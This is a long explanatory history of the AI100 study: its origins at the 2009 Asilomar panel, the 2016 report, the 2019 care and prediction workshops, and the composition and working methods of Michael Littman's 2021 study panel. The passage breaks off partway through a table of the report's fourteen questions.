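# Michael Littman and the AI100 2021 Study Panel: how the report was made and structured

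## The AI100 project and its first report, 2014 to 2018

*Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* (2021), by Littman, Ajunwa and colleagues, is the second report of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100). AI100 is a Stanford University project intended to assess AI and its effects on society every five years for at least a century. Michael Littman, a professor of computer science at Brown University, chaired the 17-person panel that wrote the report as answers to 14 questions. AI100 published its first report in 2016 and its third in 2026. Smith (2026) summarized the third in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*.

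To understand several decisions behind the 2021 report, readers need to know about the first one. A panel led by Peter Stone, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, wrote that report in a hurry and on a deliberately narrow subject. The project goes back to an earlier panel, which met when few people outside computer science thought much about AI.

### The panel at Asilomar

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a computer scientist at Microsoft Research, was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). He set up a panel on the long-term future of AI and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI lists 25 panel members. Their task was to examine what advances might come and when, the social and legal problems that success might cause, and the fear that people could lose control of intelligent machines.

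The members split into three groups, which conferred by email and telephone for several months before meeting in February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference center in Pacific Grove, California. The chairs, Horvitz and Selman, explained in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009) that they chose Asilomar partly because it is pleasant and partly for its symbolism. Molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss recombinant DNA, and that meeting had come to stand for scientists taking responsibility for their own work. The chairs noted that the biologists' situation was different, because they had met during a moratorium, when discoveries were arriving fast. AI in 2009 was a field of "relatively graceful, ongoing progress", and its own researchers openly called the pace somewhat disappointing.

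The panel generally doubted that there would be an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design successors more intelligent than themselves, or that people would lose control of AI systems on a large scale. The group that studied these fears suggested that scientists explain to the public why they were comfortable. It also wanted more research on how to verify the behavior of complex systems, and some members wanted a proper definition of "intelligence explosion" before anyone argued about its likelihood. The group on nearer problems discussed privacy, cooperation between people and machines, and malicious software that might learn about its victims. The group on law and ethics considered liability for the acts of autonomous systems and the oddity of machines that appear to have feelings.

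### A hundred years at one university

Horvitz concluded that one study could not deal with all this. His slides for a 2016 presentation, *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, include "value in repeating exercise" among the AAAI panel's findings. His framing memo, *Reflections and Framing* (2014), had made the case at more length. It proposed a program that would run for a century, look far ahead and build up an archive for later participants. He wanted them to ask, among other things, how well people had predicted advances in AI in the past, since a single panel would be badly placed to judge its own predictions.

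The memo lists eighteen topics, including democracy, criminal uses of AI, markets, neuroscience and the philosophy of mind. Warfare and the loss of control of AI systems are also on the list, but Horvitz did not intend the study to be mainly about dangers. He complained that useful systems were slow to reach hospitals, schools and roads, losing money and lives, and he expected such delays to keep mattering more than the concerns some people had voiced about AI.

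Horvitz said he wanted a university to run the study because it would be "the most stable and nurturing host" for such a long project. He chose Stanford for its record in AI research and its strength in related subjects, including law, medicine, ethics and psychology. Russ Altman, a Stanford professor of bioengineering and computer science who guided the project at the start, also cited stability. He told Schaffhauser (2015), in *New Stanford AI Study To Last 100 Years*, that nobody could know what AI would mean in 50 or 70 years, but "it's a pretty good bet that Stanford will be around".

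Horvitz's ties to Stanford also helped. He had two degrees from the university and knew its president, John Hennessy, as a fellow computer scientist. He brought the idea to Hennessy, who liked it, according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford to host 100-year-long Artificial Intelligence study* (2015). Horvitz proposed the project in early 2014, and the university accepted it that June. He and his wife Mary funded it through an endowment meant to last as long as Stanford does.

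Sources differ slightly on when AI100 launched. The Standing Committee, which oversees AI100, dates the launch to the fall of 2014 in its preface to the project's first report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016). *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact* (Grosz and Stone, 2018), the fullest account of how that report came about, gives December 2014. Barbara Grosz, a computer scientist at Harvard and the first chair of the Standing Committee, wrote the article with Stone.

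### Who decides what

Horvitz's memo divides the work among a Standing Committee, a Study Panel and a faculty director at Stanford. The Standing Committee has a rotating membership and continues between reports. Every five years it recruits a Study Panel, and it may give the panel terms of reference, which AI100 calls a charge. It is also responsible for bringing the finished report to people who might use it. The Study Panel works for about a year, assesses AI's progress and its effects on society, and writes the report with its recommendations. The faculty director handles administration and runs the program. In his 2016 slides, Horvitz showed the committees and panels on a staggered timeline extending to 2115.

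The committee chooses a report's subject, and the panel decides what to write about it. Much of the report's shape is therefore fixed before its chair has a panel to lead, which limits the credit or blame due to a chair such as Littman.

In practice the Standing Committee and the Study Panel were close, and both had close ties to the earlier AAAI panel. Four of the seven people on the first Standing Committee (Grosz, Horvitz, Alan Mackworth and Tom Mitchell) had served on the AAAI panel, as had five of the 17 people who wrote the first report, including Stone. Horvitz, who conceived and funded the project, stayed on the committee until 2019, according to the list of past members in AI100's *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* (2021). He had no seat on the Study Panel, and his role was no secret. But Grosz and Stone describe the AAAI panel as a "largely field-internal reflection" and write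 that AI100 was to look outward as much as inward. With so many of the same people in charge, looking outward would take deliberate effort.

AI100 now operates out of the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). Sheila McIlraith of the University of Toronto, the current chair of AI100's Standing Committee, also served on the 2008 panel.

Because five years is a long time between studies in this field, AI100 started an annual companion, the AI Index, after the first report. The Index tracks the volume of activity in AI, technical progress and effects on society. Its original steering committee included Yoav Shoham from the first Standing Committee and the economist Erik Brynjolfsson from the first Study Panel, and its first edition appeared in December 2017. The Index has since become an independent initiative at Stanford HAI, which published the ninth edition,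 *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026).

### How Stone's panel made the 2016 report

At the launch, the founders expected to have several years to shape the project, find a topic and bring in people from the social sciences and humanities. They abandoned that timeline within a few months because, Grosz and Stone write, AI was entering daily life and attracting public attention too quickly. The Standing Committee drew up a shorter schedule, recruited Stone as chair and worked with him to assemble a panel of 17.

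Before it wrote the charge, the committee chose a theme for the report, "AI and Life in 2030", over a survey of AI's subfields or a study of one technology, such as machine learning, or one area of application, such as healthcare. It preferred a theme because the uses of AI would affect one another and would arrive in a society that was changing in other ways. It limited the study to large urban areas, where it expected many AI technologies to come together in people's lives, and then to a typical North American city, because cities differ greatly around the world and the panel had little time.

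All seven committee members signed the *Charge of the AI100 Standing Committee to the 2015-2016 Study Panel* (Grosz, Altman and colleagues, August 2015). They asked the panel to identify AI advances that might come within 15 years and their likely influence on daily life in cities. They also asked it to work out what research, engineering, policy and law those advances would require, and how people could steer the outcome to benefit society. They wanted the panel to examine how AI technologies interact with each other and with the activities around them, rather than treat each technology in isolation.

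The panel started work in mid-fall 2015 with no earlier report to copy. Its members brainstormed online in a series of sessions, refining their list of topics until it covered the parts of city life where AI seemed most likely to make a difference. In February 2016 they met in person at AAAI's annual conference and spent a full day drafting the sections. They then revised the drafts for months with the general reader in mind. At a last meeting in July, during the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), they agreed on the main messages, which appear as short statements in the report's margins. Grosz and Stone give the year of that conference as 2017, but it must have been 2016, because the report appeared on September 1, 2016.

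The panel had to accept the committee's choice of city and year, but it had considerable freedom over what to cover. In its online sessions, it chose eight domains: transportation, home and service robots, healthcare, education, low-resource communities, public safety and security, employment and the workplace, and entertainment. The abstract of the charge gives a rather different list of examples, which includes the environment, interpersonal relationships and "self-perception" but not education or entertainment.

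For each domain the authors looked back 15 years and forward 15. They built the report in three layers, so that a reader could stop after the executive summary, go on to a five-page overview, or read the detailed chapters. They wrote for the public, industry, governments and AI researchers. The Standing Committee stayed involved after giving the panel its charge. In their acknowledgments the panel members thanked Grosz for mediating between "two large, very passionate committees", which suggests some lively argument.

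The panel gave little weight to positions it considered excessively optimistic or pessimistic because, Grosz and Stone explain, it wanted a sober assessment by people at the heart of the field. In the executive summary, the panel accordingly reported finding "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". That was defensible in 2016, when the panel could point out that every AI application took years of specialized work. The policy is riskier for a study meant to last a century, since a panel that sets aside the extremes at the outset may be slow to notice when one of them becomes plausible. Grosz and Stone were still describing general-purpose AI as science fiction in 2018. According to Smith, one of the main points of the 2026 report is that risks once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging.

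### What Grosz and Stone conceded

The first report got plenty of attention. Grosz and Stone mention coverage in the *New York Times* and on the BBC, requests to translate it, and its use in university courses. They also say it helped shape workshops sponsored by the White House science office. In February 2017 the prime minister of Finland invited Stone to speak when he announced a national AI strategy. Grosz and Stone chose these examples and had a strong interest in the report's success. The examples are better evidence that officials read the report than that it changed what they did.

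Grosz and Stone accept the main complaint from some readers, that the panel should have been more diverse in both geography and academic field. They blame the short schedule. Of the 17 authors, 15 worked in the United States or Canada, and the other two were at the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay and at Bar-Ilan University in Israel. The committee described the panel as AI experts together with "AI-savvy scholars in law, political science, policy, and economics". It did not mention philosophers, historians or sociologists, although the panel's charge included deliberation about ethics.

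The 2016 report also omitted military uses of AI. The project's leaders attribute this gap to the decision to write about city life, not to lack of time. Warfare had been one of Horvitz's eighteen topics in 2014, but the theme the founders picked a year later excluded it. The Standing Committee acknowledged in the 2016 preface that the implications of AI for defense needed careful monitoring, and Grosz and Stone wrote that they expected future panels to address them.

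By 2018 the Standing Committee, which had recruited the narrow panel, had begun to remedy the problem by adding members from the social sciences and humanities to the committee itself. It was also designing what Grosz and Stone call "a more inclusive planning and reporting process". They wanted later studies to have more international involvement and a wider scope, and they asked for advice on the next one. In 2019, before writing the next charge, the committee brought in scholars from other disciplines through two workshops.

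## The two workshops and the charge to the panel, 2019 to 2020

Of the seven people who signed the 2015 charge for the first report, only Altman and Grosz are among the 13 Standing Committee members that Littman and colleagues list in the second. Stone, who had chaired the first panel, now chaired the committee. The newcomers included an anthropologist (Mary Gray of Microsoft Research), a philosopher (Patrick Lin of California Polytechnic State University) and a sociologist (Judy Wajcman of the London School of Economics). Computer scientists still held most of the seats, but the committee had more expertise of its own in ethics and social science when it began planning the next study.

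### An open call

In March 2018 the committee invited scholars anywhere to propose "study-workshops", meetings that would each examine one subject in preparation for the next report. Wright (2018) publicized the invitation in *AI100 Call for Proposals*, a post on the Computing Community Consortium's blog. The committee would give two winning groups $15,000 each and help with organizing, and it might fund a third. It wanted AI researchers to work with historians, philosophers, anthropologists, economists, lawyers and people from business and government.

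HPCwire's *Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence Call for Participation* (2018) gives the full rules for a contest in two rounds. Applicants had six weeks to send an abstract of no more than 500 words. The committee would then ask at most ten of them for a full proposal of up to 2,500 words, due at the end of June, and tell them the result by mid-August. The committee meant the first round to be easy to enter. It received more than 100 submissions from around the world and funded two.

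The money was modest, and both groups also found other sponsors. Influence was probably the bigger attraction, because the committee announced that the results would "form the substance of the 2020 AI100 Report". The committee had picked the report's theme itself in 2015, but this time outsiders proposed subjects and the committee chose among them. In its preface to the 2021 report, the committee does not explain why it preferred these two. All 12 organizers of the winning workshops worked in the United States or Europe, and both meetings took place at American universities, so the call widened the range of disciplines more than the range of countries.

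Accounts differ slightly on why the committee wanted workshops. According to Stanford News' *Stanford-led snapshot of artificial intelligence reveals challenges* (2019), AI was moving faster than expected and the organizers felt that some issues could not wait for the next full study. The committee says in the 2021 preface that it was responding to feedback from some readers that the first report's panel was too narrow. Both may be true, but the 2018 call fits the committee's version better, since it presents the workshops as preparation for the next study rather than an extra study in between.

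### Coding Caring

The first workshop took place over two days at Stanford in May 2019. It covered what the organizers called "Intimate AI": devices that supervise children, virtual pets that watch over people with dementia, and chatbots that help treat veterans with post-traumatic stress disorder. Fay Niker, a political theorist and former postdoc at Stanford's ethics center, chaired it. Her fellow organizers were Thomas Arnold, Morgan Currie, Andrew Elder, Jessica Feldman and Johannes Himmelreich, whose work included government data, emotions in AI and the ethics of collective action.

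According to a project page from Stanford PACS, the university's Center on Philanthropy and Civil Society, participants would first try to define care in its relational, physical and psychological dimensions, rather than go through care work one setting at a time. They would use that definition to propose when machines could and should provide care, then turn their answers into recommendations for designers through group discussions and a design challenge. The organizers wanted to know what idea of care existing products embody, whether a machine can be equipped with qualities such as attentiveness and compassion, and which forms of care Intimate AI might be better placed to give than a human being.

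The participants came from health and AI companies, design, and research. Some drew on the feminist ethics of care, a school of moral philosophy that starts from relationships between people who depend on each other. Others drew on bioethics, political theory, postcolonial theory or the study of labor. Niker, Himmelreich and colleagues published the results in *Coding Caring*, dated October 31, 2019.

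Participants concluded that care itself cannot be encoded in technology. A device can do tasks whose outcome a programmer can specify, such as reminding someone to take a pill or tracking their health. Empathy and emotional support are not tasks of this kind, so a machine that did every task on a caregiver's list would still not provide them. The participants recommended building new technologies into existing relationships between caregivers and the people they look after, as a supplement rather than a replacement. "Care is not a problem to be solved", Niker told Stanford News, and she called the idea of a technical fix for loneliness "baffling".

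Littman and colleagues credit the workshop with raising a problem about ElliQ, Intuition Robotics' companion robot for older people. Relatives can use an app to check on someone who lives alone through the robot's camera, which may leave the family, rather than the older person, in control of the data. Participants also recalled that medical facilities had adopted electronic record systems with little input from doctors and nurses. They saw this as a warning about institutions buying systems before consulting the people who will use them.

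These conclusions are close to where the organizers started. Before the workshop, they had already listed as a concern that treating loneliness, trauma and stress without dealing with the causes is superficial. A two-day discussion could sharpen that view but could not test it by, for example, following patients who used such devices. The advice to supplement human care is also hard to apply to the many people who have nobody to care for them. The participants would probably answer that a shortage of caregivers is a social failure, and that a cheap robot makes it easier to leave that failure alone. That may well be right about policy, but it gives less help to a person who is alone now and has to choose between a robot and nothing.

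### Prediction in Practice

The second workshop met for two days in June 2019 at Cornell Tech, Cornell University's campus in New York City. Two Cornell research groups, the AI, Policy, and Practice Initiative and the Digital Life Initiative, ran it together with Upturn, a nonprofit that studies technology and justice. The organizers were Solon Barocas, Miranda Bogen, Jon Kleinberg, Karen Levy, Helen Nissenbaum and David Robinson. The MacArthur Foundation and the Cornell Center for the Social Sciences supplemented AI100's funding.

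This group began with systems that public bodies had tried to use, rather than with a concept, as Coding Caring had. The organizers invited people who had designed or deployed such systems, along with scholars of computer science, law, sociology, social work, philosophy and other subjects. They wanted to learn from these practitioners what it was like to maintain an AI application and fit it into a larger system, according to AIhub's *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100)* (2021), an account of a conference session with some of the organizers.

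Streiff (2020), in *Two Workshops, a Report, and a 100-Year Study of AI and Society*, names the four cases:

- Pretrial risk assessment, in which software estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again if released before trial.
- Screening in child protection, where an algorithm helps officials decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to pursue.
- School start times, for which an algorithm proposed a new timetable.
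- The prediction of high-risk infections in healthcare.

The third case differs from the others because a proposed timetable is not a forecast about a particular person, and a bad timetable does not put anyone in jail. As in the other cases, though, officials were using a computer's output to make a decision that affected many people.

The best-known proposal from the workshop was that predictive systems should carry "expiration dates". A model applies patterns from past data to new cases, and it keeps using the same patterns after the world changes. Altman told Stanford News that conditions shift in every field, so the people who rely on a model have to update or reassess it. An expiration date would force an agency to do this at a set time instead of waiting for somebody to notice a failure.

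The COVID-19 pandemic soon provided an example. In AI100's *WQ1. How are AI-driven predictions made in high-stakes public contexts*, the section of the 2021 report that came out of this workshop, the panel pointed out that traffic, shopping and emergency room use all changed rapidly, potentially invalidating models trained on earlier data. This shows how models can become outdated, but it is weaker support for fixed expiration dates. A model set to expire in 2022 would still have failed in the spring of 2020, and an agency would have needed continuous monitoring to catch the failure. A stronger argument for a fixed date is that the agency must show the system still works before renewing it, rather than leaving critics to show that it has gone wrong before the agency will withdraw it. By 2021 the panel was raising expiration dates as a question for policymakers, not as a firm recommendation.

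### The hope of less biased decisions

Participants also qualified one of the more hopeful statements in the 2016 report. Stone's panel had warned that predictive policing might target innocent people, but added that well-deployed prediction tools could "actually remove or reduce human bias". When Grosz and Stone reprinted the passage in 2018, they inserted a reference to *Machine Bias*, an investigation that the news organization ProPublica had published in May 2016, a few months before the panel's report. *Machine Bias* reported that software used across the United States to predict future crimes was biased against Black people.

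The workshop examined what "well-deployed" would have to mean. Robinson stressed that an algorithm does not make the final decision by itself. A judge or caseworker reads its output and then decides, so how they use the output needs as much scrutiny as the output itself. Suppose that a risk score is less biased than the average judge, but that judges follow it when it recommends detention and often override it when it recommends release for defendants from one group. Their decisions could then be more biased than before, and an evaluation of the software alone would miss this.

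Models can age here too, so a tool that treats two groups alike when an agency adopts it may not do so five years later if policing or the population has changed. None of this shows that prediction tools make bias worse, and the participants did not reject them. They still considered the 2016 panel's hope possible, but an agency would have to show that it held for its own staff and data, and check again later.

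Altman said that both workshops had concluded that AI needed regulation, but participants left open whether the industry could regulate itself and, if not, who should regulate it. In the first report, Stone's panel had warned, as one of the main messages in the margins, that poorly informed regulation could stifle innovation, which it called "a tragic mistake". The two positions are compatible, since one can want regulation and want it to be well informed, but the workshop participants were more worried about having no rules.

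### The second charge

The Standing Committee drew on the workshops and the AI Index to write the next Study Panel's charge, "Permeating Influences of AI in Everyday Life: Hopes, Concerns, and Directions". In the preface to the report by Littman and colleagues, the committee explains that AI was now touching people's lives "in a critical and personal way", citing loan approvals, criminal sentencing, healthcare, emotional care and online recommendations. Several of these are workshop subjects, which suggests that the workshops influenced the charge's overall theme as well as supplying particular questions.

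In the first charge, in 2015, Grosz and colleagues asked for a forecast about North American cities and warned the panel to expect surprises. Now the committee wanted a deeper study of the effects AI was already having on people and societies worldwide. It also gave the panel more direction about the report's form. Stone's panel had chosen its own topics, while Littman's received a very broad subject, a suggested set of questions, most of which later panels could answer again, and a request to say what had changed since the first report.

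The workshops supplied two of the 14 questions in the finished report, although the committee had promised applicants in 2018 that the workshops would provide the "substance" of a report. By January 2021, when the panel was at work, AIhub was describing the coming report as based "in part" on the workshops. This retreat was probably sensible, since two subjects could not have covered AI's effects on the whole world.

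The committee concedes that even the broader charge could not cover all of AI's influences on society. It singles out military AI, which the first report had left to later panels. The 2021 report discusses it as a case study in its answer about the role of governments. The committee explains that debate was continuing worldwide and opinions were evolving. This is a weak reason, because the project was designed to return to the same subjects every five years and record how opinions change.

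The date of the charge is uncertain. In the preface, the committee dates it to the summer of 2019, but the accompanying link is labeled "2020 Charge", and the panel did not start work until mid-fall 2020. Summer 2019 is possible, since both workshops had met by the end of June. But Niker and colleagues did not publish their report until the end of October, so the committee would have had to work from drafts or from what its members had heard. Completion in the summer of 2020 would match the first charge, which was dated August 2015 and whose panel began that fall. In that case, "2019" would be a mistake. The committee may also have drafted the text in 2019 and finished it a year later. The final version more likely dates from 2020, which would mean that the committee completed it after the pandemic had begun.

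## The panel Littman chaired and how it wrote the report, 2020 to 2021

With the charge ready, the Standing Committee needed a chair, and Littman was its first choice. Stone explained the choice in *AI100 report hones in on latest social, ethical issues around artificial intelligence*, an article in The Brown Daily Herald, the student newspaper at Littman's university. He cited Littman's expertise, his "skill and desire to be able to reach out to the public" and his ability to reconcile different views.

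Littman earned his doctorate at Brown in 1996 and joined its faculty in 2012. He works mainly on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. His department also lists game theory, computer networking and solving analogy problems among his subjects (Brown CS, 2022). He had chaired two of the field's main conferences, so he had experience getting large groups of researchers to meet deadlines.

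He had also put unusual effort into explaining AI to outsiders. In February 2020 the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) chose him as a Leshner Fellow. The fellows spend a week together working on how to communicate science to the public, according to *Michael Littman Has Been Named An AAAS Leshner Fellow* (Singh, 2020). The panel began work later that year. AI100 does not seem to have published when it recruited Littman, so it is unclear whether the fellowship played any part in his selection.

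The charge included care, a subject close to Littman's own work. He had once taken part in a proposal to the National Science Foundation (NSF) for robots that would help people live at home for longer. He told The Brown Daily Herald that researchers at the time were pushing to release new applications as quickly as possible, and that he had since come to see the complexity much more clearly. The panel later adopted the care workshop's advice that machines should only supplement human caregivers.

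### What the chair controlled

Littman had less power than his title suggests, because the committee set the questions in advance and had a large say in who sat on the panel. Brown University's *New report assesses progress and risks of artificial intelligence* (2021) credits the committee alone with assembling the members. The Brown Daily Herald reports that the committee and the chair did this together, which is more believable, since Stone and the first committee had worked that way in 2015.

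In their acknowledgments, Littman and colleagues warmly thank committee members for commenting on "everything from tone to detailed word choices" in the drafts. There is no sign that the committee overruled the panel on any finding. Still, people who set the questions and then comment line by line on the answers have a lot of influence over a report, even if they never insist on anything.

Stone's position was especially strong because he had led the first panel, whose report the second panel had to comment on, and now chaired the committee that oversaw those comments. The second panel's members pointed this out in the annotations, the appendix in which they compare the two reports. They still observed that the 2016 report had offset many potential harms with "abstract descriptions" of a more positive future.

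That left Littman to lead the discussions, get 17 people to agree on a text in under a year, and present the result to the public.

### The 17 members

The table is based on the biographies in the report by Littman and colleagues. It first lists people with a doctorate in computer science or a closely related technical field.

| Member | Field | Affiliation in 2021 | Country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Littman (chair) | Computer science | Brown University | US |
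| Craig Boutilier | Computer science | Google | US |
| Finale Doshi-Velez | Computer science | Harvard University | US |
| Charles Isbell | Computer science | Georgia Institute of Technology | US |
| Hiroaki Kitano | Computer science | Sony AI; Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology | Japan |
| Melanie Mitchell | Computer science | Santa Fe Institute; Portland State University | US |
| Julie Shah | Autonomous systems | Massachusetts Institute of Technology | US |
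| Toby Walsh | Artificial intelligence | University of New South Wales | Australia |
| Ifeoma Ajunwa | Sociology, law | University of North Carolina | US |
| Guy Berger | Economics | LinkedIn | US |
| Morgan Currie | Information studies | University of Edinburgh | UK |
| Gillian Hadfield | Economics, law | University of Toronto | Canada |
| Michael Horowitz | Political science | University of Pennsylvania | US |
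| Karen Levy | Sociology, law | Cornell University | US |
| Terah Lyons | Technology policy | None listed | None listed |
| Steven Sloman | Psychology | Brown University | US |
| Shannon Vallor | Philosophy | University of Edinburgh | UK |

Thirteen of the 17 panel members worked only at universities or research institutes. Berger and Boutilier worked in industry, and Kitano worked in both industry and academia, as the head of Sony AI and a professor in Okinawa. Lyons had been the founding executive director of the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit. The mostly academic panel's questions included how universities and companies should divide the work of developing AI.

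Several members had earlier ties to AI100. Currie had helped organize the workshop on care and Levy the one on prediction, so the panel had a firsthand source on each. Shah had served on the 2016 panel, and Lyons sat on the steering committee of the AI Index. Kitano was connected through Stone, who ran Sony AI's American branch and taught in Texas. Only Boutilier had been at the 2009 Asilomar meeting, whereas five of the first report's authors had belonged to the AAAI panel, so by this measure the project was depending less on its founding circle.

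In its preface, the committee promised several kinds of diversity, and some are evident in the members' biographies. These refer to nine women and eight men, whose jobs range from lecturer and assistant professor to dean and chief executive. The mix of subjects was also wider than in 2016. Nine members, including two sociologists and a philosopher, trained mainly outside computer science and engineering, although the panel still had no historian or anthropologist.

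The claim of geographic diversity is weaker. Eleven members worked at American institutions and five elsewhere: two in Britain and one each in Canada, Japan and Australia. Lyons had no listed affiliation but had built her career in American technology policy. Four members were based outside North America, up from two in 2016, but two of the four were at the same university. All five countries where members worked are rich. The committee had asked the panel to consider societies worldwide, but nobody on it was based in Africa, Latin America, China or India. The 2016 panel had included a member at the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay.

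The committee might reply that "home geographic regions" could mean where people come from instead of where they work. That kind of diversity is reasonable to want, but it would not give the panel much direct knowledge of how, say, a Kenyan lender or an Indian hospital was using AI in 2021. Grosz and Stone had blamed the first panel's narrowness on a rushed schedule, but the committee did not have that excuse the second time.

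### Who counts as an insider

The committee considers AI100 reports unusual because they belong to a long series and insiders write them. In its preface to the 2021 report, it counts as insiders people whose main job for many years has been building AI algorithms or studying what AI does to society. Littman and colleagues use stronger language in the abstract they posted with a copy of the report in October 2022, describing each author as "deeply rooted in AI research".

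The description fits the eight members with technical doctorates if AI research means building AI systems or developing the theory behind them. The rest fit only under the committee's wider definition, which most of them easily meet. Ajunwa studied the governance of workplace technologies, Currie studied automation in the welfare state, and Vallor had worked at Google as an AI ethicist.

It is a stretch to call AI's influence on society the main professional activity of Berger, Sloman or Horowitz, though each had something useful to say about AI. Berger analyzed LinkedIn's data on jobs and hiring, Sloman studied how people reason about causes and share knowledge, and Horowitz's interests ranged from military innovation to the role of leaders in international politics. Oren Etzioni, who served on the 2016 panel and then headed the Allen Institute for AI, described the authors more accurately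 when he told GeekWire that they were experts "both inside and outside of the field".

Littman told Brown University that the panel was almost half social scientists and half computer scientists, and that he was "very pleasantly surprised" by how much the social scientists knew about AI. He said people from many different areas were now "rightly considered AI experts". Someone who has spent years watching judges use risk scores does know things about AI that most programmers do not. But knowing what the next generation of systems will be able to do is a different kind of knowledge, and using the word "expert" for both can make a panel seem equally authoritative on everything.

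None of the technical members' biographies gives large language models as a current focus, though Kitano had worked on language processing earlier in his career. The Standing Committee did have a language specialist, Percy Liang of Stanford. Michael Wooldridge of the University of Oxford, who chaired the third panel, gave a talk in November 2026 about that panel's findings. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Goes Mainstream* (2026), the talk partly covered why the field's "own insiders" had underestimated how much the transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, would improve as developers made it larger. More language specialists might have helped the 2021 panel, but perhaps not much, since the pace of progress surprised many of them too.

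### Writing without meeting

The panel started in mid-fall 2020. In January 2021, AIhub expected the report to appear late that year, and the panel published it on September 16. The work took about as long as Stone's panel had taken for the 2016 report. Stone's panel had also worked largely online but had met twice in person. Because of the pandemic, Littman's panel never did.

Littman does not appear to have published an account of how he divided up the writing. It can't be inferred from the order of the names on the report, because everyone after Littman is listed alphabetically. But two assignments are public. Shah led the work on the annotations, and Hadfield led the work on the question about open challenges for the field, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *New report from AI100 Study Panel examines biggest promises* (2021).

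Hadfield's section suggests that a lead author could visibly influence the content. She directed the institute and researched what she calls the science of normativity, meaning how societies form and enforce their norms. She had also helped organize a workshop on cooperative AI. In the answer, the panel names "noticing and exhibiting normativity" as one of three particularly important challenges and describes cooperation between machines and people as an overarching one. Another lead author would probably have chosen different challenges. If the other sections worked the same way, Littman's choice of who wrote what may have affected the report's content more than his own drafting did.

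Sloman probably drafted the answer about human intelligence, since it begins with the idea that intelligence is collective and he had co-written a book on collective thinking. Currie and Levy probably wrote up their workshops. These are guesses, and the panel published the whole text under all 17 names.

In the report's acknowledgments, the panel members credit Stone with finding "clever solutions" to "not-uncommon" differences of opinion. Littman told The Brown Daily Herald that there was less conflict than he had expected. Both can be true, since Littman was comparing the conflict with his expectations. Some of the disputes may have been between the panel and the committee, because the acknowledgments refer to contributors in general.

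Littman named military AI as a particularly controversial topic. Some members thought it could be beneficial and others wanted a ban, and he said outspoken advocates on each side found common ground. He did not identify them, but judging by the biographies, Walsh and Horowitz were probably among them. Walsh had helped release an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons, and Horowitz had worked in the policy office of the US Department of Defense.

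In the passage the newspaper quotes, the panel calls further military use of AI in "training, logistics and surveillance" apparently inevitable and urges governments to acquire the expertise to make it safe. An opponent of autonomous weapons and a former Pentagon official could both sign that without changing their minds, because these uses are easier to accept than weapons that choose their own targets. Committees often reach agreement this way, but it makes the text less useful to a reader who wants to know where the experts disagreed and why.

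The panel also had professional writing and editorial support from Hillary Rosner, assisted by Philip Higgs and Stephen Miller. Altman and Jacqueline Tran coordinated the panel and the committee. Another 22 people gave advice or feedback on technical matters such as the use of AI in healthcare. It made sense to seek help on that subject because Doshi-Velez was the only member whose own research was largely about healthcare.

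### The title and the launch

There seems to be no public account of who chose the title *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms*. The 2016 report took its title from the committee's theme, but this title did not come from the charge. It fits the panel's main conclusion that AI had become much more capable and widespread, and that its harms had become more urgent as a result. Sloman described the main message similarly, as the "mixed reception" that AI was getting in society.

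On publication day, Littman told Brown University that AI had made "the leap" in five years from research labs and other controlled settings to affecting people's lives. His example was the artificial background in a video call, which requires a computer to separate a person from the room behind them many times a second. He said this might have been possible in a laboratory five years earlier, but not on everybody's computer.

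Early praise came mostly from people with ties to the project. Horvitz told the university that he was impressed. Etzioni, who had no part in the second report, also liked it, but he thought the panel had understated AI's economic importance by calling it "comparatively small" so far. He pointed out that AI is often one component of a product from a company such as Apple or Amazon, so its contribution is easy to miss.

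Altman, Stone and Littman led the public launch on September 28, which consisted of two hour-long online broadcasts at 9 a.m. and 5 p.m. California time. Stanford HAI's *AI100* (2021), which advertised the launch, listed Littman as the report's "Lead Author". According to Stanford HAI's *AI100 Agenda* (2021), Littman moderated the discussion in both broadcasts, seven other panel members took part, and half of each discussion period went to audience questions. He also gave an invited talk on the report at AAAI's conference in February 2022 and a Stanford seminar in February 2023, about ten weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

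Littman told The Brown Daily Herald that he imagined the whole series lined up on a shelf one day, and wanted his panel's "time capsule" to record accurately what was on people's minds in 2021. By that standard, a mistaken forecast is not a failure if well-informed people believed it at the time. This suits a study meant to last a century, but it was less useful to the officials and companies the panel was also writing for, who had to act on the report right away.

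Littman moved to the NSF in 2022 to direct its division for information and intelligent systems, and he co-chaired the 2023 update of the US government's strategic plan for AI research. His Brown Technology Innovations profile lists him as chair of the Standing Committee for the 2026 report. But by October 2026 AI100 listed McIlraith as chair, so either the plan changed or Littman handed over the job before the report came out.

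## The fourteen questions in 2021 and their reuse in 2026

Littman's panel organized the second report around 14 questions, whereas Stone's panel had divided the first into eight domains of city life. The report opens with a five-page list of the questions and a short summary of each answer. The full answers take up the next 59 pages, followed by a one-page conclusion, the members' biographies and the annotations on the 2016 report.

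Twelve of the 14 are standing questions (SQs), which the Standing Committee wanted later panels to be able to answer again. The other two are workshop questions (WQs), which came out of the 2019 meetings. The table paraphrases the standing questions, grouped by kind, and gives the approximate length of each answer.

| Kind | Question | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| Technical progress | SQ1: Which pictures show important progress in AI and its influence? | Pictures only |
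| | SQ2: What are the most important advances? | 6 |
| | SQ3: Which unsolved grand challenges are the most inspiring? | 6 |
| | SQ5: What are the prospects for more general AI? | 4 |
| | SQ12: Does building human ways of thinking into machines work in the long run? | 3 |
| Human intelligence | SQ4: How much better do we understand human intelligence? | 5 |
| Society and government | SQ6: How has public opinion changed, and how should experts inform people? | 4 |
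| | SQ7: What should governments do to make AI responsible? | 6 |
| | SQ8: What should universities and companies each do? | 5 |
| | SQ9: What are the most promising opportunities? | 5 |
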